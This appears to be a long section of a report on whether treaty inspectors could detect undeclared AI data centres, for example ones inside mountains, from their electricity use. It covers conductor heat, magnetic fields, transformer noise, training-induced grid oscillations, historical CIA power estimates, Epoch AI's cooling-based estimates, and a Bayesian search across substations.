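Overhead conductors also warm with the square of the current, but a line with plenty of spare capacity hardly warms. If two 220 kV circuits share 150 MW, each conductor carries about 207 amperes. At that current, a Drake conductor produces about 3 watts of heat per meter, enough to warm it by 1–2 °C in a light wind. The conductor covers less than 1% of a 3.5-meter pixel, so the pixel's measured temperature would rise by about a hundredth of a degree.

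Sag is slightly easier to measure. A 300-meter span that sags by 8 meters contains about 57 centimeters more wire than the straight distance between its towers. Each additional degree Celsius lengthens the wire by about 6 millimeters and lowers the middle of the span by up to 4 centimeters. The load in this example would add less than 10 centimeters of sag, while a 10 °C change in air temperature could add 40. Utilities put sag and tension sensors on some of their lines, but an outsider would need a precise survey of the span and the local weather data, and at this load even a small error in that data would obscure the load's effect on sag.

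#### The heat of the whole site

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so an inspector who can measure the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water can calculate the load. A 150 MW load would warm about 3.6 cubic meters of water a second by 10 °C. The inspector would have to subtract any waste heat that on-site generators add to the water.

The heat is much harder to measure after the water has mixed with a lake or the sea. Teague and colleagues calculated that 150 MW spread through calm water 35 meters deep would warm it by about 0.7 °C. They expect the warming in most open coastal water to be smaller than the natural variation.

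Happer and colleagues also considered hot air from vents, which makes the view behind it shimmer. They calculated that an observer 3 km away with a 6-centimeter lens could easily see the shimmer from exhaust air 30 °C hotter than its surroundings. The method needs a distant background, so it works from a neighboring hillside but poorly from a satellite. It could locate a vent but would not measure the load.

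### Magnetic fields

A current I in a long, straight wire produces a magnetic field at distance r:

B = μ₀I / (2πr)

Here μ₀ is a physical constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. The three currents in a balanced circuit add up to zero at every moment, so their fields would cancel completely if the conductors were all in the same place. In practice one outer conductor is slightly nearer to the observer than the middle one, and the other is slightly farther away. If neighboring conductors are a distance d apart, an outer conductor's field differs from the middle conductor's by a fraction of up to about d/r. The currents in the two outer conductors are a third of a cycle apart, so the difference between them is √3 × I. When r is much larger than d, the remaining field is approximately:

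B = μ₀I / (2πr) × √3d / r

The magnetic field of a three-phase circuit falls with the square of the distance, while the field of a single wire falls only in proportion to the distance. The table gives calculated fields for a 220 kV circuit that supplies 150 MW with 415 amperes per conductor. These values are for perfectly balanced currents and leave out currents in the ground and in the cables' metal layers.

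| Distance | Single wire, 415 A | Overhead line, conductors 7 m apart | Buried cables, 0.1 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8,300 nT | 7,300 nT | 140 nT |
| 100 m | 830 nT | 100 nT | 1.4 nT |
| 1,000 m | 83 nT | 1.0 nT | 0.014 nT |

The unit is the nanotesla (nT), a billionth of a tesla. The approximation is poor for the overhead line at 10 meters, so that figure is the exact sum of the three fields.

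The main problem is that every other power line nearby also produces a field at 50 or 60 hertz. A village line that carries 100 amperes on conductors a meter apart produces 3.5 nT at 100 meters, more than the buried 150 MW supply does at that distance. Sensitivity is less of a problem, because an airborne sensor that Happer and colleagues describe has noise of about 0.00005 nT when it averages for a second, far below the field of the cables at 1 km.

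Small imbalances between the phases also complicate the measurement. If 1% of the current returns through the ground instead of the other conductors, the field from that current falls off more like that of a single wire. At 1 km it would be about 0.8 nT, nearly as strong as the balanced field of the overhead line and almost 60 times that of the cables. According to Happer and colleagues, airborne sensors detect lines by these unbalanced currents, from up to 40 km away or through 100 meters of earth. Such detection could help find a buried supply, but the imbalance doesn't reliably rise and fall with the load, so measuring it would not show how many megawatts the supply carries.

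To estimate the load, an observer needs a sensor close enough for the target line to dominate its readings, and accurate positions for the conductors. At 100 meters from an overhead line, a 10% error in the distance changes the estimated current by about 20%. The observer also needs the voltage to convert the current into power.

Happer and colleagues suggested two ways to monitor a line from 100 km or more. One was to detect the radio waves emitted by electrical discharges from the conductors, since these waves depend on the voltage. The other was to use radar, which might pick up small vibrations that unbalanced currents cause in the wires. They had no demonstration of either method, and said both would need considerable work.

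The machinery inside the mountain also produces a magnetic field, but its strength falls with the cube of the distance. The group put the method's range at about 1 km and called its outlook uncertain, partly because they had no good estimate of how strong such fields are. They recommended measuring ordinary commercial machines first.

### Sound and vibration

A transformer hums because its iron core changes length slightly as it magnetizes. This happens twice in each cycle of the current, so the main tone is 100 hertz on a 50-hertz grid and 120 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. The strength of the core's hum depends mainly on the voltage, which the utility keeps nearly constant. The windings vibrate at the same frequency, but their vibration grows with the square of the current.

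Suppose a transformer's core produces 70 decibels at some distance and its windings produce 64 decibels at full load. Halving the load would reduce the windings' sound by 12 decibels, but if the two sounds simply add, the total would fall by only about 1 decibel. A change in the wind could easily alter the measured sound by more than that. A microphone may therefore show that a transformer is switched on, but it gives a poor estimate of the load.

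Teague and colleagues argue that a tone at 100 or 120 hertz identifies very little on its own. They were considering data centers under water, where ships, wind farms and pumping stations emit energy in the same band. The argument is at least as strong on land, because every substation hums. They suggest that an analyst would also have to study the overtones, confirm that the source stays in one place, and check that nobody has declared an installation there.

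If the transformers are inside the mountain, the rock may carry their vibrations to the surface. Happer and colleagues rated geophones, sensitive ground-vibration sensors, as promising at distances of up to 1 km. For vibrations of up to 250 hertz, they estimated the sensors must be within 200–600 meters of the source in solid rock, or 20–60 meters in soil. With at least three sensors, an analyst can locate a machine, which could reveal a ventilation duct or a hall full of pumps.

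The clearest recording in the study came from a 1 MW tunneling machine about 50 meters below the surface. The group expected fans, elevators and other everyday machinery to be much quieter. Lasers that measure vibrations from a distance were about 30 decibels noisier than a geophone even in favorable conditions, and the group judged conventional versions impractical for measuring ground vibrations from more than a fraction of a kilometer away.

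### Power swings from AI training

Data centers that train AI models also disturb the grid in a distinctive way. Thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use drops and recovers together. Conventional data centers run many independent tasks whose fluctuations mostly average out.

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power measurements from a large training job on H100 servers. Most of the power fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (swings per second). The researchers warn that swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts could match the natural frequencies of generator shafts or long transmission lines and damage equipment.

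Estimates of the swing depend on how far the power is assumed to drop. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s if every chip falls from full power to idle. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average drop of about 30%. Servers for the same number of chips need 128 MW, so the drop would be about 38 MW. Ko and Zhu note that measurements from the next generation of sites were not yet public.

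Utilities have seen such effects. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reports that North America's grid reliability organization issued its most serious level of alert in May 2026, after large oscillations and events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared within seconds.

#### A measured case in Virginia

Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced one set of power swings to its source in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*. In July 2025, the utility Dominion Energy noticed that power on a 230 kV line was swinging by 10–15 MW about once every 2.5 seconds. Another line had just gone out of service, so at first the grid itself appeared to be unstable.

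The engineers compared recordings from several substations and found that the swings came from one of two loads at a 100 MW data center. That load had been swinging the same way before the outage, which only forced more of its power onto a single line. Records going back about a year showed that the frequency of the swings varied. It was 0.7 hertz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 hertz in the July event, but it was most often 0.2 hertz.

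This is strong evidence that a utility can locate a fluctuating load of this size, but weaker evidence that it can recognize AI training, because the study does not report what the computers were doing.

#### Recognizing training with a fast meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could detect training from the rhythm of its power use. The rhythm drifts as individual chips slow down or recover, so they used a program that tracks a changing frequency. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

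All the recordings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger the program. An operator could make the rhythm harder to follow, but in small-scale tests the most effective method made training much more expensive. The test suggests a fast meter at the site would be useful, but researchers still need to try it at a real data center.

### Whether a distant sensor could locate the load

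All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, so a change in load affects the frequency everywhere. A sensor plugged into any wall socket on the grid could detect a large enough change in load, but the frequency alone would not show where the change started.

If the whole grid acts as one spinning mass, a regular swing in load changes the frequency by:

Δf = ΔP × f₀ / (4π × E × f₁)

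ΔP is the size of the swing on either side of the average, f₀ is the grid's normal frequency, E is the energy stored in the spinning generators and f₁ is the number of swings a second. The calculated 66.7 MW drop corresponds to a smooth swing of about 25 MW on either side of the average. At one swing a second, this would move the frequency by about 0.004 hertz on an island grid with 25 gigajoules of stored energy, and by about 0.00007 hertz on a continental grid with 1,500 gigajoules. A regular signal that small might be detectable above the background in a long recording, but the recording wouldn't show where the signal came from.

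Swings in power flow and voltage carry more information about location, but they weaken quickly with distance. In Virginia, the swings spread over several lines and transformers at the next large substation, and the engineers found no relevant effect at the nearest power station. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) relies on sensors at the points where individual power stations and large customers connect to the grid. In most countries, only the grid operator has the data from those sensors.

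*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) examines phasor measurement units, the synchronized sensors that many utilities already use. These work well from 0.1 to 2 hertz, which includes the main frequency of power swings in most AI training, but can understate faster swings. Recorders that store the full voltage and current waveforms capture those better but produce far more data.

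Sensors in private homes could provide evidence of a data center's load without the utility's data. CleanTechnica describes a Bloomberg analysis of plug-in sensors from the company Whisker Labs. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion of the voltage waveform were within 20 miles of significant data center activity. heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that grid operators and utilities questioned the findings. Even if the correlation is real, a 20-mile radius covers about 3,300 square kilometers, and factories or solar inverters can also distort the voltage. The analysis started from known data centers, so it doesn't show that the sensors could find an unknown one.

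### How batteries and software smooth the swings

An outsider can't count on seeing these swings, because utilities are pressing data centers to remove them. Choukse and colleagues describe limits on how fast a site's power draw may change and how strongly it may fluctuate at sensitive frequencies. They compare three remedies: software that gives the chips extra work during pauses, chip controls that limit sudden changes in power, and batteries or other storage in the racks.

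Storage charges when the chips pause and discharges when they compute, so the grid supplies close to the average power. The storage doesn't have to hold much energy. If 100,000 H100s compute for 0.8 seconds and pause for 0.2, smoothing the 66.7 MW swing takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, while batteries that could run a 150 MW site for five minutes hold about 12,500. Wear is a bigger problem, since one swing a second adds up to more than 31 million a year. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the smoothing hardware in some newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one or two years, depending on use.

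Software has already smoothed the load at a large site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that gives idle chips meaningless calculations. It removed the training pulses from the cluster's power draw and reduced performance by less than 3%. Hardware can smooth the load too. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that combine power caps, stored energy and deliberate extra work by the chips.

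An operator may install all of this just to satisfy the utility, so a smooth load is weak evidence that a site is not training AI. Smoothing does not hide the load from an ordinary meter, because a battery only shifts consumption by a few seconds and running meaningless calculations increases it.

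## How accurate estimates from power infrastructure have been

Without meter readings, analysts have to estimate a site's load from its power lines, transformers and generators, and they have seldom been able to check these estimates against the true figure. The best-documented attempt is the CIA's study of Soviet atomic plants in the Urals in 1958 and 1959. Epoch AI now estimates the power of AI data centers, but mainly from their cooling equipment, which can be hidden inside a mountain.

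### The Urals estimate

The CIA wanted to know how much power the atomic plants used because their output was proportional to it. The three most important sites were the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the plutonium reactors at Kyshtym, and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. Soviet censors kept data on the region's electricity secret. According to Lowenhaupt, the CIA had only two serious studies of the whole network, both German intelligence reports from 1944.

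In August 1958, Charles Reeves found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. He had once managed Boston's power supply from a similar room. Censors had covered the names and meters on the control board, so Reeves first had to find a station he could recognize. He identified the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators, because a Soviet trade journal had published a diagram of its line connections. From there he followed lines described in the press to other stations. A British delegation had seen five generators at one station and eight at another, and both numbers matched the symbols on the board.

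Reeves also used distances from published reports. A Soviet book gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles, but when he measured that distance along the railroad, he reached Verkh-Neyvinsk instead. A balloon photograph then showed that the line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so he concluded that the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two atomic sites.

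The work took about five months. Reeves later recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. In April 1959 he estimated the supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and to Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. The complex near Nizhnyaya Tura apparently used up to 100 MW.

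#### Why Reeves used lines and power stations

The substation panels on the control board showed only switches, so Reeves couldn't count transformers. He could count generators, however, and the press sometimes gave their ratings. Power that enters a network has to leave it somewhere, which gives a simple balance:

Site load = output of the stations serving it + power from elsewhere − load of their other users

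Lowenhaupt doesn't give Reeves's arithmetic, but other sources allow a rough reconstruction. The National Photographic Interpretation Center put the Nizhnyaya Tura station at 550 MW in 1961. The board showed five generators at a second station, Verkhniy Tagil. *История становления и развития уральской энергосистемы в 1920–1950-е гг* (Липовцева, Михеев and colleagues, 2017), a Russian history of the Urals grid, lists the first of these at 100 MW. If the other four were the same size, the two stations had 1,050 MW. Subtracting 100 MW for the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura leaves 950 MW, close to Reeves's figure.

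This calculation assumes that both stations ran at full power. Stations in Sverdlovsk province, where both stood, averaged only 73% of their capacity in 1955, even though the region was often short of electricity. At that rate, the two would have supplied about 670 MW after the same subtraction, and the rest would have had to come from elsewhere on the grid.

Line capacity alone would have given a figure nearly twice Reeves's estimate. He concluded that seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines supplied Verkh-Neyvinsk. At 800 amperes each, they could carry about 1,880 MW. One of the 220 kV lines also connected the plant to Sverdlovsk, so some of that capacity may have served other users.

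The estimate for Kyshtym had a wider margin of error, probably because its electricity could come from several power stations. Argayash supplied most of it, but stations to the north, south and west provided backup.

### Whether the photographs were an independent test

A U-2 photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura in July 1959. Lowenhaupt reports that a detailed study of the images showed that the 1,000 MW estimate was about 10% too high. That implies a true figure of roughly 910 MW, well within Reeves's margin.

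The images were a good independent test of the network Reeves had drawn, and confirmed that the substations were much as he had deduced, including one at Verkh-Neyvinsk that the magazine had cropped out of the picture. They were a weaker test of the load because analysts still had to estimate it from the equipment, perhaps with some of the same background information as Reeves. For example, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's 1961 list of power stations takes many of its capacities from other reports.

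Soviet equipment was also unfamiliar. In his account of the earlier U-2 flights, Lowenhaupt recalls that skilled interpreters and outside consultants could need months to interpret a picture of an atomic plant. The images of Tomsk showed enrichment buildings about one sixth the size of those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which drew about 2,000 MW. If power use is proportional to size, the Tomsk buildings needed roughly 330 MW.

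Clouds covered Kyshtym during the U-2 flight in July 1959 and in the satellite images that analysts used in 1961. Lowenhaupt does not report any check of the 150 MW estimate.

#### What Russian sources add

Липовцева and colleagues had access to Soviet archives but give no measured load for any of the three sites. They repeat the CIA's figures, which total 1,250 MW, so their book isn't independent confirmation.

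They do point to a Soviet table in which unnamed "other sectors" used 53% of the region's electricity in 1956, and suggest that this category hid the atomic plants. The Urals generated 37.5 billion kilowatt-hours that year, so 53% is an average of about 2,270 MW. But the table has no separate entry for aluminum, copper or chemicals, and the Urals had large aluminum smelters. The 2,270 MW is therefore an upper limit for the atomic plants, and is too high to test an estimate of 1,250 MW.

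Another check is the plant's output in separative work units (SWU), which measure how much sorting of heavier and lighter atoms a plant has done. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) estimates that Verkh-Neyvinsk could produce 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962. Its totals for the whole Soviet program imply that a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium took about 211 SWU.

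The Verkh-Neyvinsk plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. This process typically takes 600,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, or about 2,800 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU). At that rate, the plant would have needed about 290 MW in 1957 and 580 MW in 1962. A load of 1,000 MW in 1959 would mean it used 1.7 to 3.4 times the typical amount of electricity per SWU.

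That is possible, because early Soviet machines were inefficient. Липовцева and colleagues quote an engineer from the Nizhnyaya Tura station who recalled that a kilogram took 800,000 kilowatt-hours in 2003 and several times more in the early 1950s. His memory of the 1950s is weak support, though, because his figure for 2003 can't describe Russian production. Podvig writes that the country stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1988 and had replaced diffusion with far more efficient centrifuges by the early 1990s.

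Podvig's capacities are estimates too, and some of the 1,000 MW may have gone to workshops and housing. Given the production figures, the CIA may have overestimated the enrichment load by much more than 10%. Reeves clearly succeeded in reconstructing the network, but the accuracy of his load estimate is less certain than the U-2 comparison suggests.

Even if the estimate was right, one success doesn't show how often the method works. Lowenhaupt says intelligence analysts rarely get such confirmation. At Tarmiya, foreign analysts saw no large power supply to measure.

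### Load and capacity at known sites

The ratio of load to capacity shows how large an analyst's error would be if they assumed the two were equal. The table compares sites with both figures available, although several of the loads are estimates.

| Site | Capacity | Load | Load as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, 1959 | About 1,880 MW (ten lines at 800 A) | 910–1,000 MW, estimated | 48–53% |
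| Kyshtym, 1959 | 300 MW (its main power station) | 105–195 MW, estimated | 35–65% |
| Power stations in Sverdlovsk province, 1955 | 2,032 MW | 1,484 MW on average, from statistics | 73% |
| CERN, in a year of normal running | About 200 MW (peak load) | About 150 MW on average | About 75% |
| 96 AI data centers, 2026 | 19,600 MW (facility power) | 11,800–15,700 MW on average, from a typical rate | 60–80% |
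| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1,445 MW (60 turbines in June) | 1,135–1,324 MW at peak, estimated | 79–92% |

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses about 1.3 million MWh a year when its accelerators run normally. The table uses CERN's peak load as its capacity, so the ratio leaves out any spare transformers. The ratio would be lower if it were based on all of CERN's installed equipment.

The figures for the 96 data centers are estimates by Epoch AI, which doesn't have a meter at each site. The range in the table for Colossus 2 is also approximate. It comes from multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW of IT power by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The dates may not match exactly, because the company was adding and removing turbines during the year. Still, the figures suggest that a site built in a hurry may run with much less spare capacity than a conventional grid connection has.

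The share of the power supply that a site uses can also be very low. Tarmiya's separators needed only about a tenth of the site's supply when the war stopped work there. For data centers inside mountains, published figures are a poor guide to this share. Lefdal's 80 MW and 200 MW, for example, are both capacities, so comparing them shows how much the site could expand but not how much electricity it uses.

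### Requested power and actual use

An analyst might find a contract or a grid application instead of a photograph. These documents show how much power the customer requested, which is often more than the customer will use.

In its 2025 long-term demand forecast, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, counted new data centers at about half the power they had requested, because earlier ones had drawn about that share. A request for 300 MW would therefore count as a load of about 150 MW. ERCOT also assumed that large new customers would connect about six months late.

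The adjustment is useful because it comes from a grid operator with access to meter readings. But a low reading can mean either that the customer requested more power than it needs or that it is still installing servers. An average for all kinds of data centers may also be too low for a site that trains AI models around the clock.

A data center's average load can be a smaller share of the power requested than of the capacity built. Suppose a company requests 200 MW but builds a data center that can use only 100 MW. If the data center ran at 60–80% of its capacity, which Epoch AI gives as typical, its average load would be 60–80 MW, or 30–40% of the request.

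The Soviet enrichment plant is an extreme case of a late start. A secret decree of April 1946, which Липовцева and colleagues cite, ordered 25 MW of grid power for the plant from May 1947 and 50 MW from August 1947. According to Podvig, the first enrichment facility didn't begin operating until November 1949. An analyst who read the decree as a record of consumption would have concluded that the plant was using a large amount of power more than two years too early.

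### Epoch AI's method and its errors

Epoch AI usually starts with the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group often has little direct information about a site's power and that cooling is a useful clue to it.

Analysts first identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite or aerial image. They then count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the area each unit covers. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Epoch AI then calculates:

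IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power. Where possible, the group checks the result against permits, company statements and the number of chips. It trusts estimates based on chip numbers more than those based on cooling, but chip numbers are harder to get. Air-quality permits list the backup generators, whose capacity often matches a site's peak load, but at the largest AI data centers backup capacity is increasingly well below the peak.

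#### How large the errors are

The product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, with the model giving 77–118% of that value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it would probably be less accurate on new sites.

A further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 100 MW of IT power, such an estimate would be between about 71 and 140 MW.

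Figures from six sources for facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest figure was 29% above that, even though the site is in the open and its owners have published information about it.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts noticed the mistake because they could see the building, but at a site inside a mountain they might have had nothing to compare the estimate with.

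Even an accurate reading of the cooling equipment gives only its capacity, which doesn't confirm how much power the computers use. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated the cooling towers' capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. This match is good evidence that the model can estimate cooling capacity. However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Spare cooling or a later revision of the estimate may explain the gap.

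#### When the cooling is out of sight

The method has trouble even with some buildings above ground. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, still tops Epoch's list, with 1,037 MW of IT power, so other evidence can evidently support an estimate when a company builds openly.

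A data center inside a mountain could pipe its heat into a lake or fjord, leaving no cooling fans to count. If a government wanted to keep it secret, there would be no public permits or company announcements either. An analyst would then have to rely on the power supply, if any of it was visible.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that power consumption and the number and type of chips are difficult to determine from satellite images, even at ordinary sites. The Federation replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support the Federation's position for sites with visible cooling, but Heim and Pilz's objection is stronger when the cooling is hidden.

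### The combined error for a 300 MVA substation

Suppose an analyst knows that a site has 300 MVA of transformers and that it is a data center. Its IT power is then:

IT power = 300 MVA × firm share × use of firm capacity × power factor / PUE

The firm share, or firm capacity divided by installed capacity, is 0.5 with two equal transformers, 0.67 with three and 0.75 with four. The site might use between 0.5 and 0.9 of that firm capacity. With a power factor of 0.95 and a PUE between 1.1 and 1.4, the extremes are:

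Low: 300 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 / 1.4 = 51 MW

High: 300 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.95 / 1.1 = 175 MW

The high figure is 3.4 times the low one, but the three uncertain values are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and they vary independently, the IT power has about an 80% chance of being between 75 and 130 MW.

The earlier example of three 100 MVA transformers and a 150 MW load can show which extra fact helps most. With a PUE of 1.2, its true IT power is 125 MW.

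| What the analyst learns | Range of IT power | High figure divided by low |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 300 MVA rating | 51–175 MW | 3.4 |
| PUE is 1.2 | 59–160 MW | 2.7 |
| There are three equal transformers | 68–155 MW | 2.3 |
| The site uses 79% of its firm capacity | 80–154 MW | 1.9 |
| There are three equal transformers, and PUE is 1.2 | 79–143 MW | 1.8 |
| A meter shows a load of 150 MW | 107–136 MW | 1.3 |

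A meter reading narrows the range most because it replaces the transformer calculation and leaves only the PUE uncertain. Counting the transformers also helps, and a good image is enough for that if the transformers are outdoors. Knowing how much of its firm capacity a site uses would help more than the count, but that normally takes a meter or the operator's records.

The calculation starts from a known rating of 300 MVA. An analyst who had to estimate it from the size of the transformer tanks could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which would widen the range to about 25–350 MW. In that case, a photograph of the nameplates or a copy of the manufacturer's order would reduce the uncertainty more than any other evidence except a meter reading.

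The assumed ranges can also be wrong. They put the load at 25% to 68% of installed capacity, which fits the estimates for the Urals plants. They would be too high for a half-finished site like Tarmiya and too low for a site with as little spare capacity as Colossus 2 appears to have.

Converting power into computing adds another large uncertainty, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. The range of 51–175 MW could supply about 35,000–120,000 H100s, or enough of NVIDIA's current racks to equal the computing power of 125,000–430,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists the first and third buildings at the Omaha site at the same 79 MW of IT power, but the first has about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened about two years later with newer chips, has about 111,000.

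## Searching a whole country for an undeclared load

Treaty inspectors may have to search a country with thousands of substations without a suspected underground site to start from. Many ordinary sites would look suspicious, and the inspectors could visit only a few of them.

The simplest national search would compare the electricity a country generates with the amount its known customers use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite a precedent in which economists compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were too high. A single data center is too small for this method to detect. In a country with an average load of 50,000 MW, the grid might lose 7%, or 3,500 MW, as heat. If statisticians know those losses to within 5%, they could be off by up to 175 MW, more than a 150 MW site draws.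 Inspectors therefore have to examine substations one by one.

### How many sites use this much power

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that the world had 10,000–30,000 data centers with a capacity above 0.1 MW, including 335–1,325 above 10 MW and 110–225 above 100 MW. These are 70% confidence intervals, and Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many sites in China and many that companies run for their own use.

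The numbers have grown since then. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) counts 1,297 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies. It doesn't define "large" in megawatts, but if most of these data centers exceed 10 MW, they alone come near the top of the 2023 range. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, but its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that only 25% of the planned power will materialize.

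Public catalogs miss many AI data centers. Epoch AI now lists 99, which average about 206 MW of facility power. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the catalog covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centers that the group has not catalogued, including many below 100 MW. According to TechSpot, some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them. A data center's absence from public catalogs is therefore weak evidence that anyone is hiding it.

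Most large loads are not data centers. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports that data centers used nearly 2% of the world's electricity in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines among the sites that draw power steadily. A search for steady loads above 10 MW would find all of these.

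### Two thousand substations and one hidden site

Suppose a country has 2,000 substations that could supply an undeclared data center, and exactly one of them does. Inspectors have a test for unusually high and steady power use, which catches 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary substations. The test will probably flag the right substation, but it will also flag about 100 of the other 1,999. The chance that any one flagged substation supplies the hidden site is:

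0.9 / (0.9 + 100) = 0.9%

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

Odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The test flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of ordinary ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A flag therefore raises the odds that a site is hidden from 1:1,999 to about 1:111.

Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a smelter that draws steady power this month will probably do so next month. Inspectors need a different kind of evidence, such as a tunnel portal within cable range, fresh excavation waste, or no local customers who could be using the power. The table adds these one at a time. The percentages in its second and third columns are invented for illustration.

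| Evidence required | Hidden sites that have it | Ordinary substations that have it | Ordinary substations left | Chance the hidden site is still on the list | Chance that a listed substation is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, steady power use | 90% | 5% | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Also a portal | 90% | 10% | 10 | 81% | 7.5% |
| Also excavation waste | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 49% | 49% |
| Also missing local demand | 80% | 10% | 0.05 | 39% | 89% |

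These figures assume that the signs occur independently at ordinary substations, but they often occur together because a remote mine can have all of them. Suppose most of the ten ordinary substations left in the second row supply mines, and eight of the ten have fresh excavation waste nearby. Requiring waste would then leave eight ordinary substations instead of 0.5, and the chance that a listed substation is the right one would fall from 7.5% to 5.7%. Comparing each mine's output with its electricity use would be more informative.

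Each added requirement also raises the chance of missing the hidden site. In the last row, the list has a 61% chance of omitting the right substation.

The example also assumes that a hidden site exists, which inspectors would not know. If they thought there was a 10% chance of one, the 89% in the last row would fall to 44%. If they investigated every substation flagged by the power test and found nothing, they could lower the 10% to about 1%. If they investigated only the substations with all four signs and found nothing, they could lower it only to about 6%. Inspectors could use the four signs to choose where to go first, but they would need to investigate every substation flagged by the power test before they could say with much confidence that a country has no hidden site.

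A search of substations also misses sites that make their own electricity. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), about two thirds of the giant data centers proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone, but some of the largest proposals are fully off the grid.

### Power monitoring in proposed AI agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that five include power monitoring. The proposals differ on how inspectors would get the data and how much they could learn from it.

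Wasil and colleagues say a country can monitor energy use without the suspect's consent, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. They expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations, and note that a government could put a data center inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the utility has to cooperate, which is a safer assumption for a treaty. Spies might obtain one utility's records, but inspectors couldn't count on that, and a government might not want to show stolen records to other treaty members.

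Iraq is a warning against expecting too much from unilateral monitoring. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* recounts that intelligence agencies had assumed they would detect early any program as large and energy-intensive as electromagnetic separation, but they failed to recognize the one at Tarmiya.

Scher and Thiergart list grid analysis as an option but prefer tracking chips, because a country could spread its training over many 6 MW sites. In their example, 20 such sites replace one data center with 100,000 H100s, and they argue that a government could afford this even if the split made training 30% more expensive. Lowering the search threshold from 100 MW to 6 MW to find these sites would add many factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers to the list of candidates.

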